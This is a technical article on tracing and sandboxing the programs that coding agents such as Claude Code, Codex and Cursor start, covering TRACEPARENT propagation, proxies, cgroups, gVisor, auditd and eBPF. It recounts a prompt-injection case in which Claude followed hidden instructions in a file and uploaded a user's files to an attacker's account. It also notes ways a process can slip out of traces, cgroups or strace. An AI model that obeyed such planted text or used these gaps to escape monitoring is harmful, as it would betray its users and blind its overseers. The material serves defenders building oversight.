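The status display can also show a program as running after it has finished. In the forum post *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, describes test runs that printed "49 passed in 10.45s" but stayed marked as running. The stop button had no effect, and processes named `log` kept using the processor until the user killed them by hand. The same thing happened with three different models, which suggests a fault in the harness. Another post on the same Google forum, *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, describes finished commands that were still marked as running after six hours. The agent would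 spend five to ten minutes at a time checking the status of a program that no longer existed.

Users of Cursor, another coding agent, have complained about programs that keep running after they should have stopped. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up* (2025), one user reports that a development server kept its port after its terminal had gone, and a reply confirms that this is a known issue. In *FastAPI run from agent mode left open*, another user reports losing one to two hours because of invisible copies of a website that the agent had started earlier. Changes to the page's styling showed up in the browser, but changes to the server code didn't, presumably because an old copy of the server was still answering. These are individual complaints and don't show how often the problem occurs.

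The most detailed account is *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* (2026), from a user who ran Cursor with WSL, the system for running Linux programs on Windows. Four test processes were still running after Cursor closed. They had been running for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. A reply on behalf of Cursor's team attributes the problem to a wrapper program that can hang while it sets up the sandbox, after which the agent tries again without cleaning up the first attempt. The processes' new parent was WSL's `/init`, with PID 2662, so a search for orphans under PID 1 would have missed them.

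By then the user could no longer open the agent session that had started the tests. The user traced them to the agent from the text of the commands, recognising `kill <pid>; bun test test/commit-read.test.ts` as something the agent had run. If the agent had started the tests through a script with an ordinary name, the process list would not have contained this clue.

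## Can child processes be made to report into the same trace?

The Cursor user linked the leftover test processes to the agent only because their commands looked familiar. It would be more dependable for the harness to attach an identifier to each command, which every program would then pass to the programs it starts. Environment variables already spread this way, because a child process normally gets a copy of its parent's environment. If one variable, usually `TRACEPARENT`, holds the identifiers of a trace and a span, any program that can read it can add its own spans to the harness's trace. This technique is called context propagation.

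### Inside a TRACEPARENT value

The format comes from web services. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines an HTTP header called `traceparent`, which one server sends to the next so that both can record their work in one trace. The environment variable contains the same string as the header. This is one of W3C's examples:

```text
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
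```

| Field | Length in hexadecimal digits | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 2 | `00` | version of the format |
| trace ID | 32 | `0af7…319c` | the whole trace |
| parent ID | 16 | `b7ad…3331` | the caller's span |
| flags | 2 | `01` | the caller may have recorded this trace |

The three hyphens bring the total to 55 characters. Neither identifier may be all zeros, and the letters must be lowercase. Tracing software must ignore a value that breaks these rules.

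The flags field is a set of eight on/off bits, and so far only the rightmost has a meaning, "sampled". A value of `09` also means sampled, because its rightmost bit is on. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation but says that programs should respect it. If the value ends in `00`, a child process that respects the flag will usually record nothing.

Suppose Claude Code runs `run_checks.sh` with the value above, and the test runner supports tracing:

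1. Claude Code opens the execution span for the tool call, writes that span's ID into `TRACEPARENT` and starts the shell.
2. The shell has no tracing code. It passes the variable unchanged to the test runner.
3. The test runner reads the variable when it starts and opens a span of its own. It keeps the trace ID, generates a new span ID (say `00f067aa0ba902b7`) and records `b7ad6b7169203331` as the parent.
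4. Before it starts a worker, the runner copies its environment and puts its own span ID into the copy, so the worker receives `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`.
5. As each span ends, the program that opened it sends it to the collector, the server that gathers the trace.

The programs never contact the harness, because the identifiers are enough to assemble the tree afterwards. An analyst can follow the parent IDs from a worker's span up to the runner, then to the execution span, and then to the `tool` span, which has the `tool_use_id` of the model's request. This identifies the exact tool call, but not which line of the script started the runner.

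Step 4 is easy to leave out. Without it, the workers inherit the original value, and their spans appear next to the runner's span instead of below it. In *(RFC)Architecture Design*, a developer describes a bug of this kind in Jenkins, a server that runs software builds. Jenkins didn't update `TRACEPARENT` for the steps inside a stage, so shell steps didn't nest under their stage.

### OpenTelemetry's rules for the variable

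W3C's standard covers HTTP, and OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* sets the rules for environment variables. NewReleases, a site that republishes release notes, lists the document's move to beta in April 2026. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), it advanced to release candidate in July, and still had that status in mid-November. OpenTelemetry links to implementations in seven languages, though the Java code is in a folder called "incubator" and the JavaScript code is in one called "experimental".

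The naming rules allow only capital letters, digits and underscores, and a name can't begin with a digit, so a library has to convert `traceparent` to `TRACEPARENT` before it looks the variable up. Setting a lowercase `traceparent` in a script has no effect on Linux, but it may work on Windows because the lookup ignores case. Some software uses a different name. A launcher from NVIDIA passes the context in `OMNI_OTEL_TRACES_EXTERNAL_TRACE_ID`, so a child that looks only for `TRACEPARENT` won't find it.

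The specification also forbids language libraries from starting child processes as part of context propagation. The library supplies the values, and the application must pass them to the function it uses to start programs. This keeps tracing code out of process creation, which is delicate, but it leaves step 4 to the author of every program. For example, a test runner that traces its own work well can still give its workers the wrong parent in the trace.

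OpenTelemetry warns against putting sensitive information in these variables. All code in a process can generally read its environment, and on many systems other processes or users with the right permissions can too. `TRACEPARENT` contains only identifiers, so exposing it does little harm. But the same mechanism can carry "baggage", named values that a developer attaches to a trace, so a customer's name in the baggage would reach every program the command starts.

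Programs typically read the variable once, at start-up. This works for a command that does one job and exits, but not for a server that handles many. A Gradle daemon, for example, would report every later build under the tool call that started the daemon, unless its client sent a new context with each build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, avoids this problem by putting the trace context in each message's `_meta` field.

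### What Claude Code passes on and what it holds back

When tracing is active, Claude Code gives every Bash and PowerShell command a `TRACEPARENT` that names the execution span of that tool call. By default, however, commands don't get this variable if `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points anywhere other than Anthropic's API, and many companies set that URL to route model requests through their own proxy. Claude Code then omits the trace header from its model requests because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise, and Anthropic controls the subprocess variable with the same switch "for consistency". An operator behind a proxy has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` to restore it.

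Claude Code doesn't pass its `OTEL_*` variables to the programs it starts. These variables contain the exporter settings, such as the collector's address and the headers that authenticate the sender. A test runner that Claude Code starts can therefore have the ID of its parent span but no address to send its own spans to.

Claude Code passed these settings on to programs run through the Bash tool until version 2.1.128, according to claudekit, an unofficial digest of its releases. Withholding them makes sense because they can include credentials. The example configuration in Anthropic's documentation puts an access token in `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_HEADERS`, and if commands inherited that variable, any package's install script could read the token.

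Anthropic's advice is to set the variables in the command itself:

```text
OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT=http://localhost:4318 ./run_checks.sh
```

The agent writes the command that starts the child process, and it may leave out the environment variables that configure tracing. The developer can set them in the script instead, but the agent could remove them if it rewrites the script. Even when the variables are set, they may have no effect, because OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* makes support for them optional for libraries.

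Claude Code itself can use `TRACEPARENT`. If a script starts a second agent with `claude -p`, the non-interactive mode, the second agent reads the variable, and its `interaction` span becomes a child of the first agent's execution span. Its model requests and tool calls then appear in the same trace. The second agent still needs exporter settings. It should find them if the operator keeps them in a Claude Code settings file, but not if they exist only in the shell that started the first agent.

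Even without a trace exporter, the second agent's log events carry the inherited trace ID, so an analyst can join them to the first agent's trace. Anthropic makes interactive sessions ignore an incoming `TRACEPARENT` because it might be an unrelated value left over from a build system or container.

### The four actions with tracing switched on

Assume that Claude Code has tracing on, talks directly to Anthropic's API, and runs the script with the collector's address set as above.

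- **A, the test run.** If the test runner has tracing code and reads `TRACEPARENT`, it reports. With suitable instrumentation the trace could name each test and give its duration and result. The workers report too, and they nest correctly if the runner passes on its own span ID.
- **B, the download.** curl inherits the variable and ignores it. The script's author can forward the value by hand with `curl -H "traceparent: $TRACEPARENT"`, since the header and the variable have the same format. If the file server belongs to the same organisation and has tracing, the request then appears in the trace from the server's side.
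- **C, the database.** PostgreSQL also inherits the variable and normally does nothing with it. The queries may still show up if the test workers' database library has tracing, because that library can open a span for each query it sends.
- **D, the nightly job.** cron starts the job in an environment of its own, with no `TRACEPARENT`. According to OpenTelemetry's *Propagators API*, looking up a missing key returns null, so a clean-up program with tracing would begin a new trace each night, unconnected to the agent's.

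The agent could write the `TRACEPARENT` value into the crontab line, but then every night's run would join the trace from the afternoon when the agent scheduled it, and that trace would keep growing. A span link, which connects one span to another without making either the parent, would fit better. Each night's run would have its own trace, linked back to the tool call, but someone would have to write the code that creates the link.

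For a child's span to arrive in the right place, four conditions have to hold together:

| Condition | What breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program inherits `TRACEPARENT` | `env -i`, `sudo` with its usual settings, `docker run` without `-e TRACEPARENT`, cron, systemd | its spans, if any, form a separate trace |
| The program creates spans and reads the variable | no tracing code, or tracing code that never checks the environment | no spans, or a separate trace |
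| The program knows the collector's address and can reach it | the missing `OTEL_*` variables, or a sandbox that blocks the connection | no spans |
| The program has time to send its spans | a crash, a kill signal, or a collector that responds too slowly | some or all spans missing |

The last condition tends to fail when the record matters most. Tracing libraries usually send a span only after it has ended, so if the kernel kills a test worker for using too much memory, the span for the test it was running is lost. A clean exit is safer, but spans can still be lost. Claude Code, for example, tries to send its remaining spans on exit but, according to Anthropic, stops after a short timeout.

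### Adding tracing to programs nobody has changed

Few developers will add tracing code to every program their agent might run, but automatic instrumentation can add it from outside when a program starts. In July 2026 OpenTelemetry released a Linux package that does this, which an administrator can install with `apt install opentelemetry`. Its main part, the Injector, changes the settings of the dynamic linker, which loads shared libraries into a program as it starts. According to OpenTelemetry, the Injector attaches to every newly started program that uses the dynamic linker. If the program runs on Java, .NET, Node.js or Python, the matching tracing code loads with it.

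The package's tracing code also sends spans to the same machine by default, on port 4317 or 4318, so a collector running there receives them without the harness setting any `OTEL_*` variables. OpenTelemetry explains that an administrator can instead put an address and credentials in a configuration file, which the Injector passes to every program it instruments. The local collector is safer, because the configuration file puts a collector's credentials back into the environment of programs the agent runs.

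Because the Injector works for the whole machine, it also covers programs that cron starts. If the clean-up job ran a Python program, that program could load the tracing code at 02:00 and report to the local collector. An operator would learn that the job ran, but not that an agent had scheduled it.

OpenTelemetry says the package isn't ready for production, and its packages are still unsigned. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether automatically instrumented programs read `TRACEPARENT`. OpenTelemetry's description of the package covers loading the tracing code and sending the data, but not reading a parent from the environment. Operators should test this for each language, because a program that doesn't read the variable will produce valid spans in the wrong trace.

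This approach can reach little of a typical command. In the scikit-learn build, only `python setup.py`, out of roughly 200 programs, runs on a supported runtime. The Injector has no visible effect on the shell, `tail`, the compiler or the assembler. Even the Python process might not report anything, because automatic instrumentation mostly covers calls to known libraries, such as those for web requests and database queries, and a build needs neither.

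Go programs need a different method, because Go normally produces a single static file that doesn't use the dynamic linker. A developer can build the program with `otelc go build` instead of `go build` to add tracing code during compilation. Datadog reports that the first stable version covers web requests, SQL databases, gRPC (a protocol for calls between services) and Redis (a data store). This helps with Go programs that the agent compiles itself, but not with those it downloads already compiled.

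Wrappers can add basic tracing to a shell script. An operator defines a shell function named `curl` that notes the time, runs the real curl, and sends a span with the arguments, duration and exit code. The operator can load such functions into every Bash script by putting them in a file and setting `BASH_ENV` to its path, because Bash reads that file before it runs a script. This would give action B its own span. The method fails for scripts that start with `#!/bin/sh`, which skip that file, and for a Python program that starts curl directly. Like the command text, a wrapper's span would miss a redirect.

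### What a child's span is worth

When child programs report into the same trace, their records are more readable than those from any other method. A span can record "test_refund failed" or the text of a database query. Datadog notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions for SQL databases recommend recording query text with placeholders by default, and the actual values only if the operator opts in. Operators should check what a child program records before turning tracing on, because Claude Code's redaction settings don't affect what the child program sends.

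Passing the variable costs almost nothing. Nearly all the expense is in adding tracing code to programs and keeping the collector reachable.

A trace doesn't show why a span is missing. It looks the same whether curl never ran, ran without tracing code, or ran in an environment that someone had cleared. Any program can also keep itself out of the trace by deleting an environment variable, and a malicious install script has reason to. A program that can read `TRACEPARENT` and reach an open local collector can also send a span with any name, any times and the correct parent. This hardly matters to a developer looking for a slow test, but an auditor should treat a child's span as the program's own report of what it did.

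### An inherited marker as a simpler tool

An environment variable can help find child processes even if the programs that inherit it don't read it. processx, a package for starting and managing programs from R, uses one to clean up processes whose parent processes have exited. When R code requests this, processx generates a random ID and starts the program with a variable of the form `PROCESSX_<id>=YES`. Every descendant inherits the variable, no matter how many programs are in between or whether they are still running. To clean up, processx scans all processes on the machine and kills those that have the variable.

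This method works on curl and PostgreSQL, which ignore `TRACEPARENT`, because they only need to keep the environment variables they inherit. It also works on processes that call `setsid`, unlike the simpler clean-up that processx uses by default, which signals the program's process group and so misses any process that has left it.

`TRACEPARENT` can serve as such a marker. Linux shows the environment that each process started with in a file called `/proc/<pid>/environ`, which the same user can normally read. While the database from action C is running, this command should print the path of its file, and with it the PID:

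```text
grep -l 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c /proc/[0-9]*/environ
```

After reparenting, the file still contains the trace ID and the ID of the tool call's execution span. An operator who doesn't use tracing could look for a coarser marker, such as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, which identifies the session but not the tool call. According to *Compare Versions*, a third-party copy of Claude Code's release notes, Claude Code sets this variable for the MCP servers it starts on the same machine.

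A scan finds only processes that are running at that moment. After the scikit-learn build it would find nothing, because the compilers have all exited. A scan also shows only which command a process came from, not what the process has done. On macOS, system protections can stop one process from reading another's environment, and processx warns that its clean-up may then fail silently.

Programs that cron or Docker's engine start don't have the marker, for the same reason that they don't have a trace context, so a scan misses them. A scan can also list the developer's own programs as the agent's. If an agent's command starts tmux, which keeps terminal sessions alive in the background, terminal windows that the developer later opens in that tmux server can inherit the agent's `TRACEPARENT`. A `claude -p` run from one of those windows would then add its spans to the old trace.

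## What does a sandbox record about the programs inside it?

A sandbox limits which files a set of processes can read or write and which network addresses they can reach. Inherited markers work only while each program passes them on, and spans need a program's active cooperation, but a sandbox applies to programs that do neither. For example, curl and PostgreSQL ignore `TRACEPARENT` but still have to stay within the sandbox. If the sandbox also keeps a log, it can cover programs that report nothing about themselves. But many sandboxes log very little, because their makers built them to stop actions rather than document them.

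### Blocked actions and allowed ones

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, restrict shell commands with operating-system tools. On macOS they use Seatbelt, Apple's framework for applying a policy to a process. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a limited view of the machine's files, processes and network. Codex can also use Landlock, a kernel feature for restricting file access, which OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes as a legacy fallback. All of these limits also apply to the programs that a command starts.

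Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, read almost everything on the machine, and connect only to approved hosts. If the developer has approved the host that serves the test data for action B, curl downloads the file and the sandbox adds nothing to the command's result. If the sandbox had blocked the host, the result would have included the host's name, because Anthropic wants the model to see what went wrong. An operator who records output may therefore find a blocked connection in the trace but not a successful one.

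Records of blocked file accesses depend on the operating system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a `--log-denials` option for a sandbox-testing command, but only on macOS. According to Mintlify, the option logs all denied operations. *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* describes the same difference in vx, a small tool that runs each task in a sandbox. vx collects violations from the system log on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap hides a forbidden path, so the program gets the same "no such file" error as for a file that never existed, and if it ignores the error, there is no sign that it tried.

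Both harnesses can send network traffic through a proxy that keeps a log. Daniel Vaughan's *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* argues that Codex's sandbox mechanisms "tell you nothing about what the agent actually did", which is too strong for network traffic but about right for allowed file accesses and program starts.

An empty sandbox log also doesn't show that every program ran inside the sandbox. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside its Bash sandbox. The `docker` command doesn't work inside the sandbox, so a developer who needs `docker run` has to exempt that command. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model can request a rerun outside it. If a missing dependency prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default.

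### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container usually surrounds a whole agent session instead of one command. It typically combines three Linux features that each leave some evidence:

- A process namespace gives the processes inside their own PIDs, starting from 1. The same process has a different PID on the host, so an investigator has to translate between the two.
- A control group lets the kernel list the container's processes and limit their resources.
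- A layered file system keeps the original image unchanged and puts every change in a separate writable layer.

An ordinary container uses the host's kernel. gVisor, a sandbox for containers, puts its own kernel, the Sentry, between the programs and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the system calls of every program in the container. When curl makes a system call to open a connection, the Sentry receives it, so it can also record it.

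gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes a way to export these records. It offers trace points, which are places in the Sentry that can report an event, for all system calls and for other events such as a container's start. Recording works like this:

1. The operator lists the wanted trace points in a configuration file. An example from Upwind, a security company, selects process creation (`sentry/clone`) and program starts (`sentry/execve`), and adds fields such as the time, container ID and process name.
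2. gVisor reads the file when the container starts. In the setup that gVisor documents for Falco, an open-source security monitor, it connects to the monitor before the application runs, so the record has no gap at the beginning.
3. While the programs run, the Sentry handles each system call as usual and also sends Falco a message about it.
4. When the sandbox exits, the connection to the monitor closes. The monitor runs outside the sandbox and can keep what it has received.

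With program starts selected, the scikit-learn build would produce about 200 records, including compilers that ran for a fraction of a second. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) also lists details that help an investigator, such as the full path behind a file descriptor and whether a process was started from outside the container. With harnesses that keep one container running and start each tool call in it with `docker exec`, the first program of each call should therefore be distinguishable from its descendants.

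The record is easier to use than an alarm based on it, as Voznika's example of an attack shows. An attacker takes over a web server, writes a script under `/tmp` and makes it executable with `chmod`. The monitor raises an alert because a web server has no reason to do that. The same rule would flag most coding agent sessions, because agents write scripts and make them executable all the time. For example, `run_checks.sh` had to be executable before the agent could run it.

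System calls also leave things out. The call that opens a connection contains the site's numeric address but not its name, and data that curl sends over an encrypted connection is already encrypted when it reaches a system call. Under gVisor's security model, an attacker may have taken over the Sentry, so the messages the monitor receives aren't fully reliable.

Isolation can hide activity from tools outside the sandbox. Sysdig, the company that created Falco, quotes Mercari security engineer Hiroki Suezawa, who couldn't use Falco with gVisor before this export existed. Falco monitored system calls to the host kernel, but the sandboxed programs' calls went to gVisor's Sentry instead.

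A virtual machine has its own kernel and process table, so the host can monitor only its disk and network traffic. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, companies' security software can therefore detect only "an opaque hypervisor process", the program that runs the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators fetch event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

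Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine too. Anthropic moved it out because any failure during the machine's start-up made Cowork unusable. The loop can now record its tool calls on the host even if the virtual machine crashes, but the programs those calls start still run inside the virtual machine.

### What the network proxy logs

A network proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs. Claude Code runs one outside its sandbox and points commands to it through variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. To download a file over HTTPS, curl sends the proxy a host name and port. The proxy checks the name, opens the connection and passes encrypted data back and forth. It can log the host and the time, but not the file's path or content.

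Programs in this sandbox that ignore the proxy variables can't connect to other machines, and UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox. A log kept by the proxy should therefore cover every outside connection a sandboxed command makes. But Anthropic tells operators who want to log or inspect the traffic to run their own proxy. Claude Code's domain rules don't apply to traffic through that proxy, so the operator has to rebuild them there.

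Codex's proxy can produce a log itself. According to OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, it sends out an event each time it makes a policy decision. For action B, the main fields would look roughly like this:

```text
event.name                codex.network_proxy.policy_decision
event.timestamp           2026-11-20T14:03:11.482Z
conversation.id           (identifier of the conversation)
network.policy.decision   allow
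server.address            files.example.com
server.port               443
http.request.method       CONNECT
client.address            127.0.0.1:51844
```

If the file server redirects curl to another host, curl must request a second connection, and the proxy logs a second event. That event records a connection missing from the command text and the wrapper's span. It doesn't show whether the download succeeded, because "allow" means only that the proxy permitted the connection, and the event has no field for a status code or a size.

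OpenAI leaves full addresses, paths and queries out of the events because a query can contain a password or a customer's name. The events also have no field for a PID or a tool call. Software that embeds the proxy can pass it the command's text when asking for a decision, but the documented event doesn't include that text. On Linux, even the client address may not identify the program that made a request. A bridge process relays the sandbox's traffic to the proxy, so the address is probably the bridge's, not curl's.

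Codex turns off network access for commands, its proxy and its telemetry by default, and an operator has to turn on all three before any of this reaches a log. If the operator allows network access but leaves the proxy off, commands connect directly and the proxy records nothing.

Logs can also lose events. The sandbox nono, whose proxy logs the requests it allows, keeps its audit events in a buffer of limited size. When the buffer is full, nono drops new events and writes a warning.

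To see full addresses and content, a proxy has to decrypt each request and send it to the server over a new encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate. Claude Code's built-in proxy has an experimental setting for this, but Anthropic designed the setting to insert credentials that are hidden from commands, not to inspect content. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also read any passwords in it, so its log needs the same protection as those passwords.

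A log of host names can also be misleading. Claude Code's proxy relies on the name the program gives it, and Anthropic warns that a program might use techniques like domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind an approved name.

The trick isn't necessary if the approved host accepts uploads. Anthropic describes a reported weakness in Cowork in which a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the connection because it went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs to function. In a log of hosts and times, the theft would look like normal use. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads requests to this host and passes only those with the machine's own session token.

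### What a comparison of files shows

A container keeps its changes in a layer separate from the original image, so an operator can compare the two. `docker diff` lists the paths that programs have added, changed or deleted since the container was created. After `run_checks.sh` runs, the list would include the database's files, the crontab with the new nightly job and, if curl saved it in the container, the test data.

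Like Roo Code's checkpoints, the comparison shows only the end state, not which program made a change or which files were created and deleted in between. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the comparison also wouldn't show that a script had read a password file. An operator can narrow down when a change happened by comparing the files after every tool call, but if an earlier call started a database that is still running, the database's changes can show up in the comparison for a later call.

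`docker diff` also doesn't cover folders that the container shares with the host, and the project is often in one of them. Git can show some of the changes there. OpenAI advises developers to start from a clean `git status` so that the agent's changes are easy to separate from their own. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* describes a sandbox that can save a git snapshot and optionally include a list of untracked files. Without that list, the snapshot could miss a new file such as `cleanup.sh`, and even with it, the snapshot would miss a new hook in `.git`.

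On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox puts empty read-only files at some protected paths that don't exist yet, and removes them after the command finishes. If something kills the session before then, the files stay behind. A before-and-after comparison would list them among the agent's changes, although no command created them.

### Why a daemon stays in its control group

A control group can list a command's remaining processes even after their parents have exited. Suppose the harness creates a new group for each shell command:

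1. It creates a group named `call-17`.
2. It starts a shell and writes the shell's PID into the group's `cgroup.procs` file before the shell runs the script.
3. The shell starts the test runner, curl and `pg_ctl`. The kernel puts each new process in the group of the process that created it.
4. After the call returns, the harness reads `cgroup.procs`, which contains the PIDs of the processes still in the group.

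In the example, the database's processes are still on the list, because neither reparenting nor `setsid` changes a process's control group. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, a process moves to another control group when someone writes its PID to that group's `cgroup.procs` file. A program could write its own PID there to escape, so the sandbox has to deny it write access to other groups' files.

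```text
group call-17                  cron's group

run_checks.sh   exited         cron
pg_ctl          exited         └── cleanup.sh, at 02:00
postgres        running
```

By the same rule, the nightly job starts in cron's group rather than `call-17`, because cron creates the process that runs `cleanup.sh` at 02:00. A container started with `docker run -d` isn't in `call-17` either, because Docker's engine handles the request and runs in its own group.

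A Gradle daemon causes the opposite error. When a second build uses the same daemon, that build's test processes appear in the group of the call that started the daemon.

Like a scan for an inherited marker, the list is only a snapshot. It omits processes that have exited, even if no process has collected their exit codes yet, according to the copy of the kernel documentation hosted by the OpenBMC firmware project.

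### What survives when the sandbox ends

PID 1 in a process namespace becomes the parent of any program inside whose own parent has exited, such as the database. When PID 1 exits, according to Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace with SIGKILL, a signal that a program can't catch or delay. This includes background jobs started with `setsid` or `&`. The database can't shut down cleanly, and an instrumented program loses any spans it hasn't sent.

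When the database stops depends on the sandbox. A container's PID 1 may run for weeks, but Codex's Linux sandbox creates a process namespace when it runs a command. The database stops when the call ends if PID 1 in that namespace exits as soon as the script finishes, but it can keep running if PID 1 waits for the remaining processes.

In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, each command has its own private `localhost`, the address programs on one machine use to reach each other. Tests can reach a database that the same command started, but a later sandboxed command can't connect to it directly, even if the database is still running.

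Deleting the sandbox doesn't undo requests that have already left it. In the Cowork case, deleting the virtual machine wouldn't have retrieved the uploaded files. Services outside the sandbox also continue any work they have already accepted. If a container has access to the host's Docker engine, any containers it starts there are outside its namespace and keep running after it is deleted.

Files in folders shared with the host survive too, and some of them can start programs later. If an agent in a container adds a pre-commit hook to a shared project, the developer's next commit from an ordinary terminal runs the hook on the host, with the developer's full access. The container neither restricts the hook nor logs what it does there.

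Both harnesses try to prevent this in their own sandboxes. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, and Claude Code's Bash sandbox blocks changes to git's hooks and configuration. Anthropic also offers a separate sandbox runtime that can wrap the entire Claude Code process. On Linux, this runtime lists the paths to protect only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates or clones during the session. Anthropic advises reviewing every writable path after an unattended run and, on Linux, everything the session created.

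A developer who checks only the hooks can still miss changes to the project's source files. An agent needs to edit those files to do its job, and the developer will probably run them later.

### The four actions in two sandboxes

In this example, the agent works in a container that runs cron. The project folder is shared with the developer's machine, a proxy logs every connection, and the harness creates a control group for each call. A throwaway container disappears when the session ends, ten minutes after the script, while a persistent one keeps running.

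| Action | Boundary record | Throwaway container | Persistent container |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, test run | any files it leaves behind; program starts only with gVisor's monitoring | nothing still running | nothing still running |
| B, download | host and time in the proxy log; the saved file | the file disappears unless it is in the project folder | the file stays |
| C, database | its PIDs in the call's group; its data files | the kernel kills it after ten minutes | it runs for three hours |
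| D, nightly job | the changed crontab | it never runs | it runs at 02:00, in cron's group |

An operator who wants to compare files from the throwaway container has to do so before deleting it. The proxy's log and gVisor's event stream are safer because both leave the sandbox while it is still running.

Stopping the persistent container also kills its processes, but the crontab stays in the writable layer. When someone restarts the container, the nightly job can resume if cron starts too. The proxy log records any connection the job makes, but nothing in the log entry links the connection to the call that scheduled the job. If the job deletes files from the shared project folder, `docker diff` doesn't show the deletions, and `git status` shows them only for files that git already tracked.

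In Claude Code's Linux sandbox, action D should fail at once because the crontab is outside the folders that commands may write to. Action D is the last command in `run_checks.sh`, so the script would then return an error even if every test had passed.

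## What does kernel-level tracing see, and what does it miss?

Every program has to make a system call to start another program, open a file or connect to a network address, and the kernel handles each call on behalf of a particular process. This is as true of a malicious install script as it is of curl and PostgreSQL, and none of them needs tracing code. The kernel therefore has information missing from a proxy log, which shows that something in the sandbox connected to `files.example.com` but not which program did, and from a control group, which lists the database's processes but not the files they opened.

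### Stopping the program at every call

The simplest tool for the job is strace, a command-line program that prints another program's system calls. It relies on ptrace, a system call through which one process can control another. Each call then takes this route:

1. The kernel stops the program as it enters the call and wakes strace.
2. strace reads the call's arguments, including any text they refer to in the program's memory, and lets the program continue.
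3. The kernel carries out the call, stops the program again and wakes strace again.
4. strace reads the result, writes a line to its log and lets the program continue.

With the option `-f`, strace also follows every process that the program starts. A developer could trace the example script like this:

```text
strace -f -e trace=%process,%network -o checks.log ./run_checks.sh
```

Developers normally don't need administrator rights to trace their own programs with ptrace. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) points out that ptrace is also the only option where customers can't access the host, such as in serverless containers.

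The constant stopping makes strace slow, and tracing can change what the script does. `sudo` normally fails under strace, because the kernel ignores the set-user-ID bit that gives `sudo` its privileges. strace also normally stays until every process it follows has exited, so the database would keep the harness waiting three hours for the call to return. The option `-D` avoids this by running strace itself in the background. A process can have only one tracer at a time, so a program designed to avoid strace can have another process trace it first.

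### The Linux audit system

The audit system is built into the kernel. An administrator gives it rules, and a background program, auditd, writes the matching events to a log. This rule records every program start and connection attempt, and labels the records `agent`:

```text
auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,connect -k agent
```

The kernel checks each system call against the audit rules, puts a record in a queue and continues. A daemon, auditd, then empties the queue. Each record includes the PID, the parent's PID, the user and the result. A rule can select events by user or parent PID, but not by descent from the harness, so an analyst has to pick out the agent's processes afterwards.

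The queue is the weak point. *go-audit*, another program that reads these events, can log the error "no buffer space available". Its documentation says this means the machine is producing events faster than *go-audit* receives them. A larger buffer may help, but the documentation recommends reducing the amount of data.

*eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, tested auditd under load by having it log 80 kinds of system call on a two-core machine. auditd lost no events, but it slowed a file-system benchmark by a factor of about eight and a script that repeatedly started `/bin/echo` by a factor of about five. It seems to avoid losing events by delaying programs until it catches up. Its records averaged 850 bytes, and three minutes of the file-system benchmark produced 26 GB of records.

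Researchers have long looked for tracing methods with less overhead. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) alternates between logging events and only passing marks from one object to the next, so fewer events need a log entry.

### Small programs inside the kernel

With eBPF, the part of the tracer that reacts to each event runs in the kernel itself:

1. A developer writes a small program, usually in a restricted form of C.
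2. When an administrator loads the program, the kernel checks it, and rejects it unless it is certain to finish and to use memory safely.
3. The kernel attaches the program to an event, such as a fork or a call to `connect`.
4. Whenever the event occurs, the kernel runs the program, which reads the PID and arguments and decides whether to keep the event.
5. If so, the program writes a record to a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that an ordinary program outside the kernel can read.
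6. The ordinary program reads the record and saves it.

The traced program doesn't wait for step 6. If the reader falls behind and the buffer fills up, new records are lost.

Step 4 makes it possible to follow one agent on a busy machine. The tracer keeps a list of PIDs in the kernel, starting with the harness:

```text
fork      is the parent on the list?   add the child, send a record
exec      is the PID on the list?      send the program and its arguments
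open      is the PID on the list?      send the path
connect   is the PID on the list?      send the address and port
exit      is the PID on the list?      send the exit code, remove the PID
```

AgentSight, the system by Zheng and colleagues, has a filter of this kind. For actions A and B, the stream would look roughly like this, without the other two actions, most of the file events and curl's name lookups:

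```text
seconds   PID    event     detail
  0.000   4100   fork      child 4210
  0.001   4210   exec      bash ./run_checks.sh
  0.004   4210   fork      child 4211
  0.005   4211   exec      curl -L -o tests/orders.zip https://files.example.com/orders.zip
  0.031   4211   connect   203.0.113.20, port 443
  0.190   4211   connect   198.51.100.7, port 443
  0.260   4211   open      tests/orders.zip, for writing
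  1.420   4211   exit      code 0
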